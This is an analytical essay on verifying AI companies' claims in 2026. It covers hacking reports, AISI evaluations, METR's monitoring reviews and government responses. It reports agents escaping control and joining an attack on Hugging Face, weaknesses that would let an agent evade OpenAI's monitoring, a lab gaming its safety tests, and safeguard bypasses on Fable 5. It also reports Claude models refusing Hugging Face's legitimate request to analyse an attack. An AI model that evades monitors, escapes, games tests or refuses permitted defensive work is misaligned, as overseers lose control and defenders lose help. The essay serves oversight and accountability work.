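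Claims about agents inside a company need more evidence than any of these. To check a statement that agents did no serious harm last month, an auditor would need a list of every system where agents run, so that the company could not leave one out. The auditor would also have to choose which transcripts to sample, see the models' unedited reasoning, and check how staff responded to each alarm. An auditor who reads only the transcripts a company provides can find errors in them but cannot say much about the others.

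### Two claims about hacking

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had broken into a few. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the campaign "with high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. It reported that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people needed at perhaps four to six critical points in each hacking campaign.

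Security researchers complained that the report gave them too little to check. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes the researcher Kevin Beaumont, who pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints, that other organisations can look for in their own systems. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". SC Media noted that Anthropic had not explained how it identified the attackers and that no government agency had publicly confirmed the attribution.

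Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. He told CyberScoop some of the company's reasons for blaming China, including the choice of targets, overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, and activity that took place during office hours and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. He said there was other evidence he could not reveal.

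Klein also described more human work than Anthropic's phrase "without substantial human intervention" suggests. People built the software that directed Claude, which he called the hardest part of the operation, and reviewed Claude's findings before it moved to the next stage.

The private recipients could search their networks for the same attackers, which might confirm that the campaign happened and perhaps who ran it. They could not confirm the report's most striking figure, the 80 to 90 per cent, because it depends on Anthropic's records of what Claude did and its estimate of what the hackers did without Claude. Even publishing every indicator would not have answered Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency. She wanted to know which tasks AI had sped up, how often people had to step in and where the model had made things up. An outsider would need prompts and transcripts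 to answer those questions.

The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its description of the attack's speed from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". Readers might have doubted the original figure, but only someone with access to the logs could correct it.

MITRE's public catalogue of hacking operations now lists the campaign as *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*. The entry attributes it to an actor with a "likely China nexus", which is more cautious than Anthropic's wording. But the entry uses Anthropic's label for the group, GTG-1002, so it is probably based largely on the company's report and adds little independent support.

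Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview were easier to check because an outside laboratory could run the model. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and considered its hacking ability so dangerous that it started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*. Sceptics accused the company of exaggerating.

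AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across the ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

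These results show that the ability was real. As AISI says, they don't show how the model would do against a well-defended company, because nobody was defending the simulated network and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The success rate is also uncertain, since three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent.

*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview in May, and that it took over the same network in six of ten attempts. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would still appear about 37 per cent of the time. The newer version also completed a second simulated network, built around industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts, which is better evidence of progress because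 the earlier version had never completed it.

The tests did not show that Mythos Preview was uniquely dangerous. Sceptics cited by Epoch AI argue that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks, and that its release did not lead to a catastrophe. The institute had estimated in February that models' hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that both models "substantially exceeded" that pace. Anthropic was therefore right that its model was a large advance, but OpenAI had made a similar one.

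Anthropic had not put Mythos Preview on general release, so most readers could not repeat the tests and had to trust the institute instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, because the institute does not sell the model. But the institute needs a company's cooperation to test a model that is not generally available.

Outsiders tested Mythos Preview's abilities much better than its safety. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that AISI and a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute published independent evaluations, but Anthropic redacted key parts of its risk report and outsiders could not reproduce its safety claims. They chose this example because they consider it the most cooperative disclosure so far. Ability is easier to test than safety because one successful attack is enough to show that a model can hack.

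### What METR was allowed to see

METR worked inside or with both OpenAI and Anthropic several times in 2026, on different terms each time.

| Subject | People and time | Material | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents | One METR employee, three weeks | Part of the monitoring and security systems | Public post in March; some findings appeared only in METR's later industry report |
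| Risks from internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | 16 February to 16 March | Each company's most capable internal models, their unedited reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored AI | Public report; companies could redact their private information but had no right to approve the text |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents | One researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, 21 July to 11 August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | 61-page private report; broad public summary, which OpenAI could redact |
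| The Hugging Face break-in | Three people, six days in July and August | About 1,300 transcripts with unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted | Public report; OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms of the work |

An Anthropic employee started the Anthropic exercise, which METR lists among its work. METR's four-company study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), had better publication terms than earlier arrangements, which required METR to submit certain reports for approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made only minor edits in response.

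Each company could leave the pilot without anyone being told, until it approved the release of its private information. METR admits that it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

The summer review of OpenAI's monitoring gave outsiders less evidence. METR and Redwood Research found several ways an agent could have escaped the monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the computers they used never left the building. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*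 reports the researchers' explanation that the pilot was not meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public.

METR usually protects against a company's editing by putting a short statement at the top of a report, saying whether the company removed anything important to the conclusions. This tells readers when something important is missing, even if they can't learn what it is. In the monitoring review, however, the evaluators could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, so the public summary has no such statement. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

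In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI chose the dates in scope. It planned a two-day visit to its premises, then invited the investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning in the public report, while the private report contained more than 100. The investigators paraphrased some of the rest and marked the paraphrases. They also could not run the internal model that was mainly responsible, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not access either.

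With six days and so much data, the team had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Commenters on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, pointed out that the team relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. One agent analysing a transcript did not clearly describe a deceptive act as malicious, though METR found no sign that the agent had misled anyone on purpose.

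METR's review of Anthropic's break-ins, with its initial eight weeks and broader terms, should be less rushed.

### Weakening the claim to fit the evidence

Some evidence is too dangerous to publish, such as prompts that test whether a model can help make a biological weapon. For these cases, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a three-tier system in which researchers should claim only as much as outsiders can check.

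| Tier | Who sees the evidence | How strong the claim may be |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone, with enough detail to rerun the test | Full strength |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors, while the public gets a summary and the reasons for secrecy | Strong but qualified |
| Restricted | Nobody outside | Background only; it cannot support a statement that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release |

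They illustrate this with an invented paper on training a model to refuse requests about weapons. The paper could state without qualification that refusals rose from 71 to 94 per cent on a public test. Its claim that the model stayed below a danger threshold on 2,400 secret prompts would go to the panel. The paper could mention 90 days of monitoring without an escalating incident, but not as a reason to release the model.

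Under this scheme, the espionage report would count only as background. Anthropic gave some partners the indicators, but no panel publicly confirmed the 80 to 90 per cent figure. The Mythos Preview tests would fit the controlled tier, because a qualified outside body ran them and published a summary that stated their limits.

NeurIPS could apply the rule only to papers submitted to it, but companies make many of their most important claims in system cards and blog posts. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies still submit significant technical work to the conference because peer review gives it legitimacy. That may be true of research, but companies can announce a break-in without peer review. Regulators and journalists could still use the rule by asking what evidence people outside the company have seen and trusting the claim only as far as that evidence supports it.

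Weaker wording also helps only if people notice it, and much of the coverage of Anthropic's July count of three incidents missed the caution in it. A visible label would make a claim's limits harder to miss, and the proposal includes one for each tier, from "Publicly Reproducible" to "Restricted Claim".

Navaie is more concerned with who decides what stays secret. The paper's scale runs from public release, through redacted release and access for vetted outsiders, to delayed release. A committee including the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no ties to the study and an outside expert would decide on each restriction. They would have to record who could misuse the material, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether a milder restriction would be enough, which level they chose, and when they would review the decision. A public log would name the committee members, and anyone could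 appeal to a new committee, at least half of whom had not worked on the case before.

The log would make it harder for a developer to pass off an embarrassing result as a security secret, but not impossible, because the lead researcher helps decide and would usually prefer a favourable answer. Navaie's rules for companies would also let an internal safety team replace the outside expert in some cases, though claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk would still need a named external reviewer.

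Navaie also checked ten alignment papers for any independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break the result, and found none. The sample is tiny and one person coded it. Even so, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of papers with such a check has an upper end of about 28 per cent, so independent checks are probably uncommon in published research, where secrecy is less of an obstacle than inside companies.

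### Who chooses and pays the examiner

A company that pays its auditor can replace one that finds too much. Accountants face this conflict too, but they work under professional rules, and ISAE 3000 is premised on examiners following an ethics code on independence and working for firms with quality controls. AI evaluation has no comparable profession yet, which matters more now that six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors.

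METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no compensation for its assessments. METR is funded by donations and promises to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove. It does accept free use of companies' models, and it used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits in the Hugging Face investigation. The credits paid for reading OpenAI's own transcripts, so they were closer to the cost of the check than to a fee. However, a company could refuse to provide credits for a later investigation.

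Outside investigators depend on companies more for access than for money. One LessWrong commenter argued that nobody should call the Hugging Face report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and decline to invite METR into the next investigation. Other commenters thought the report was far better than having only OpenAI's account. METR partly concedes the criticism. It says that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

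The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The terms give little reason to doubt what METR reported, since it published unflattering details such as the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack. But OpenAI decided which dates and questions were in scope, which gives more reason to doubt that the report covers what mattered most. Requiring independence can also exclude experts. Vishwarupe and colleagues would bar panel members from judging any company they had worked with in the previous five years. If the same rule applied to whole organisations, METR could not examine Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI, and few others know those companies' systems as well.

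Evaluators can test a model without the developer's permission if anyone can download it. METR tested two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 without the company's involvement. Evaluators need permission to test a model that exists only on its developer's computers. They also need employees who are willing to talk, and the dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers may have made such employees harder to find.

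Companies have their own fair worry, reported by The Straits Times, that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, with work on unreleased models open only to the researchers directly involved, who refer to it by codename. These rules protect the companies but leave fewer colleagues able to question a finding before METR publishes it.

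The most damaging term for readers may be a company's right to withdraw unannounced. ISAE 3000 lets an examiner withdraw if they can't get the evidence, but METR's four-company pilot let the companies withdraw without anyone outside knowing. Readers can learn a little from a company's inclusion in the report, since it chose to stay, but nothing from another's absence. METR could prevent this by announcing each review, with its scope and terms, on the day it begins, so that any company that left would have to do so publicly.

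## How do governments act on claims they cannot check?

Unlike METR, a government can order a company to hand over its records or withdraw a model. But officials often have to decide whether to use those powers when their only evidence is an industry insider's word.

The US State Department faced claims it could not check in March 2024, when a report it had commissioned on the national security risks of advanced AI came out. Gladstone AI, the small company that wrote the report, had spoken to more than 200 people, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. TIME reported that Gladstone passed on concerns some employees had shared in private. One employee worried about a lax approach to safety, and another thought their laboratory could not contain the human-level system it expected to build soon. An expert with "direct knowledge" of one company's practices judged that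 the company was gaming its safety tests.

Gladstone did not name the people or their companies. Many of the people feared losing their influence at work if they spoke publicly. Anonymity protected them, but readers could not tell which company had weak containment or whether several complaints came from one person, and no company had anything specific to deny.

The report carried a notice that it did not reflect the government's views. Its boldest recommendation was to outlaw training models with more than a set amount of computing power. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, thought the government was extremely unlikely to adopt this, and it did not. One author had left Gladstone to run a political campaign group for AI safety, so sceptics could dismiss the report as advocacy. The break-ins of 2026 made the complaints about containment look more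 plausible, but they do not prove that those employees were right about their own laboratories two years earlier.

### Nineteen days in June

In June 2026 officials acted on an insider's claim much faster. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5, the public version, had extra safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

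The shutdown order followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform hacking tasks it should have refused, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so bad news about Anthropic could cost Amazon money. That is a reason to believe its researchers found a flaw, but not that the flaw was serious enough to justify a shutdown.

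Commerce disclosed no specific threat. The public heard the government's case mainly from David Sacks, who had already left his post as White House AI adviser, and from an unnamed senior official.

| Question | Government's side | Anthropic's side | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How serious was the flaw? | It made a cyber weapon usable | It was narrow and exposed a few minor vulnerabilities | The prompts Amazon used and the model's answers |
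| Was the danger new? | Grave enough to need urgent action | Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same | The same tasks, run on both companies' models |
| Did the government have to act that day? | Officials begged for hours, and Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw the model | Officials had offered only verbal evidence | The messages between the two sides |

Whether the withdrawal made sense depended largely on what other models could do. In a made-up example, withdrawing the models costs $1 billion, and there is a 10 per cent chance that attackers will use the flaw to do $20 billion of damage. If no other model would serve the attackers, the withdrawal prevents an expected $2 billion of damage and is worth its cost. If four in five of them could switch to GPT-5.5, it prevents only $400 million and is not worth it. So withdrawing the models could have been a mistake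 even if officials were right about the flaw.

The government had an independent laboratory that could have compared the models in private, and the Commerce Department already had an agreement with Anthropic to test its models before release. Instead, the two sides argued in public about results that the public could not see. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic in an open letter. They could judge what other models could do without seeing Amazon's results, so their letter is better evidence about those models than about the flaw.

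Anthropic was the only party well placed to contest the order, but it complained that the government had given it "only" verbal evidence, as quoted in Mentat's *Export controls, turned inward*. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts such decisions from the statute companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. Anthropic could still have argued that the department had exceeded its powers. A Harvard Law Review blog essay points out that the order covered the models themselves rather than particular dangerous answers, and that the department had previously held that potential access to controlled information does not count as releasing it.

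The two sides reached a deal before any court weighed these arguments. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. In the letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would go only to approved American organisations. Anthropic also added a safeguard that it said would block some harmless requests. The deal does not establish that there was a serious security hole, because a company might agree to these terms just to get its product back.

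The government and Anthropic were also already on bad terms. In March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the designation was right. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" and says the bad relationship made it hard to tell whether officials were acting on safety concerns or against a company they disliked. A published threshold would have let outsiders check whether the government was treating Anthropic like its competitors.

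Restricting a model can harm defenders too. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, it asked Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models for help, but both refused because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. Hugging Face used a model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead. BTPM reports that Alex Stamos, an executive at a software security company, blamed the White House's restrictions. But the June order did not cover Opus, so Anthropic's own caution was probably part of the problem.

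### The government as a second insider

Ten days before the June order, President Trump had signed a less restrictive executive order. It told agencies to write a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and it stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the treatment of Anthropic made the scheme voluntary in name only. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a wider release on 8 July.

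In that article, Adam Conner also accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects that outsiders cannot tell.

On 4 August the White House went through its finished AI evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but refused to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). People who had attended the briefings described some of its contents. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reports that it applies to models that have state-of-the-art abilities, pose national security risks and are closed, meaning their developers do not let others download them. It does not clearly define "state of the art". *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (Axios, 2026) adds that it has no process for companies to report publicly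 on incidents caused by unreleased models, and that the companies involved were essentially relying on memory of its contents. Some in the industry told Semafor that companies that had not attended might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about (*White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*).

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products, and who gets early access, without oversight from Congress or the public. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to release the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing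 Framework*.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's letter of 30 October. Officials had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them in full. The records were the seven-page framework, a draft executive order that the government cited as the record covering its legal authority, and 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. The government warned that unauthorised disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and also relied on commercial confidentiality and legal privilege.

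Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A published hacking test would show developers what to train for and attackers what the government worries about. But the test is separate from the rule that decides which models must take it. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that encryption export rules long stated publicly what key length triggered a review, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. Neil Chilson of the pro-market Abundance Institute made the same distinction in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026): "There is no good reason to hide how the program works."

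Officials who have tested an unreleased model have access the public lacks, so their statement that it is safe to release is also an insider claim. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and the reviewers approve every safe one. If they also catch 80 per cent of the dangerous ones, their approval lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. If they catch only 10 per cent, it lowers the chance to about 9 per cent. The public does not know how many dangerous models the reviewers catch, because it has not seen the standard or the results.

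The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal laboratory, could supply some of those results. Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to ask about reports that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the centre, since renamed, has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent head. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people see this as a threat to the centre's independence, while others hope it will bring more money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

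Britain's AISI published its tests of Mythos Preview, which were the best outside evidence of what that model could do. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the American framework bars companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Americans could lose published test results of a kind their own government no longer provides.

In a letter released by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), senators gave the administration 30 days to explain its policy in an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. That would let the public read the rules, while only legislators would see the classified parts.

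### Investigating the companies that disclosed

State governments responded to the companies' own admissions mostly by asking for evidence. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led 15 states in a letter to OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face. According to her office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, they told the company to preserve all relevant documents and data, ensure that no employee suffered for protected whistleblowing, and stop the kind of tests that had led to the attack until it could show they were under control.

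The demand to preserve records required no judgement about whether OpenAI was telling the truth. It placed little burden on the company and kept open the chance to check its account later. Stopping the tests would be a much greater burden, and the letter alone could not force OpenAI to do it.

California went further. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the attack in September and served a subpoena around the end of the month, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). A subpoena obliges a company to produce records, so investigators do not have to rely on its blog posts. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that OpenAI replied that it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards, notified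 affected organisations and published its findings. Bonta sued about seven weeks after serving the subpoena.

Singh reports in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. According to Singh, this is the first official US enforcement action to deal with rogue agents.

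European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each briefed them on the July incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October the Commission's AI Office asked both companies for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both that month, though these might slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

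Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to models still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Act does not apply during tests, but does once a model escapes and affects the European market, as in the Hugging Face case. On that reading, a company that admits to an escape may be providing evidence that the Act applies to it.

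### Does this punish candour?

Companies could conclude from 2026 that openness brings government scrutiny. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that Anthropic invited such scrutiny by loudly publicizing its model's hacking abilities. Later, the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta as well, but the AI Office sent its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose admissions had drawn the most attention.

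Fines can discourage a company from confessing if it faces the same fine whether it confesses or gets caught. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum European fine is €300 million. If it confesses, it risks the full amount, but if it stays silent and has a 30 per cent chance of being found out, it would pay €90 million on average. A company that cared only about money would therefore confess only if doing so brought the fine below €90 million.

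Governments can encourage companies to admit failures by reducing, but not removing, the consequences. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, waives the punitive part of its fines for companies that find a violation through their own audits, report it within 21 days and correct it, among other conditions. An AI regulator could do the same and still make companies compensate their victims. It could also investigate the whole industry, as the FTC is doing, so that being the first to disclose a failure does not trigger an inquiry.

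Governments have also mostly pursued companies for their conduct before disclosure. California's lawsuit concerns how OpenAI ran its tests, and the 15 states complained that its public response was vague. If regulators excused such conduct because the company had disclosed it, any company could avoid responsibility by publishing an account of what it did.

Disclosure continued after the investigations began. In late September, after California had opened its inquiry, OpenAI revealed that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. This is weak evidence that investigations do not deter companies from disclosing incidents, because OpenAI was already under pressure and the affected government agencies would have been hard to keep quiet. Outsiders also cannot count the incidents that companies chose not to disclose.

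### Lawmakers and the November warnings

Employees' warnings had begun to influence officials before Axios published its November article about unreleased models. In September, a bipartisan group of attorneys general cited insiders' warnings and the companies' incidents when it urged Congress to regulate large AI developers.

After the article, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the next year, International Business Times reports. Casar's proposal would address the article's main weakness, which is that readers could not question its sources. A committee could ask each employee which model they meant, whether they had seen it escape control or only heard about it, and how often it happened. Lying to Congress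 is a crime, and a closed session could protect trade secrets.

A hearing would still have limits. Casar's party controlled neither house when he spoke, so it could invite witnesses but not compel them, and employees who volunteer to testify risk losing their jobs. Members of Congress also cannot run the model themselves. They would learn more by calling the employees to testify and demanding the test records they described.

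The administration has been calmer. Trump has pushed back against the idea of slowing AI development, and had earlier rejected stricter regulation because he thought it would weaken the United States against China. Neither position shows that the employees are wrong, since a danger can be real even if acting on it has drawbacks. His AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on the risks within 120 days. Its charter reportedly proposes examining whether laboratories should be legally required to report breaches and hacks to the government (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). At its first meeting, the group planned procedures for such warnings but did not discuss new laws or regulations, according to UA.News' *President Trump’s task force to commission report on AI risks*.

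### The White House Accord

The Trump administration's main response so far is a one-page agreement. On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. They committed to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an external firm and reviews by each company's board, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports. Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

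On 3 December officials and the companies set dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

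The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the standards are due. Each company will choose its auditor and largely write the criteria the auditor applies. This could still improve on 2025, when most companies had no such auditor, and an auditor hired early could help make the standards testable.

The accord is still voluntary, so a company that misses a date breaks no law. A company that falsely claimed in public to have met a commitment might face legal trouble, because the FTC can act against deceptive statements and its chairman helps lead the task force. The dates announced on 3 December include no commitment by the companies to publish their auditors' findings, or by the auditors to tell the government if a company dismisses them.
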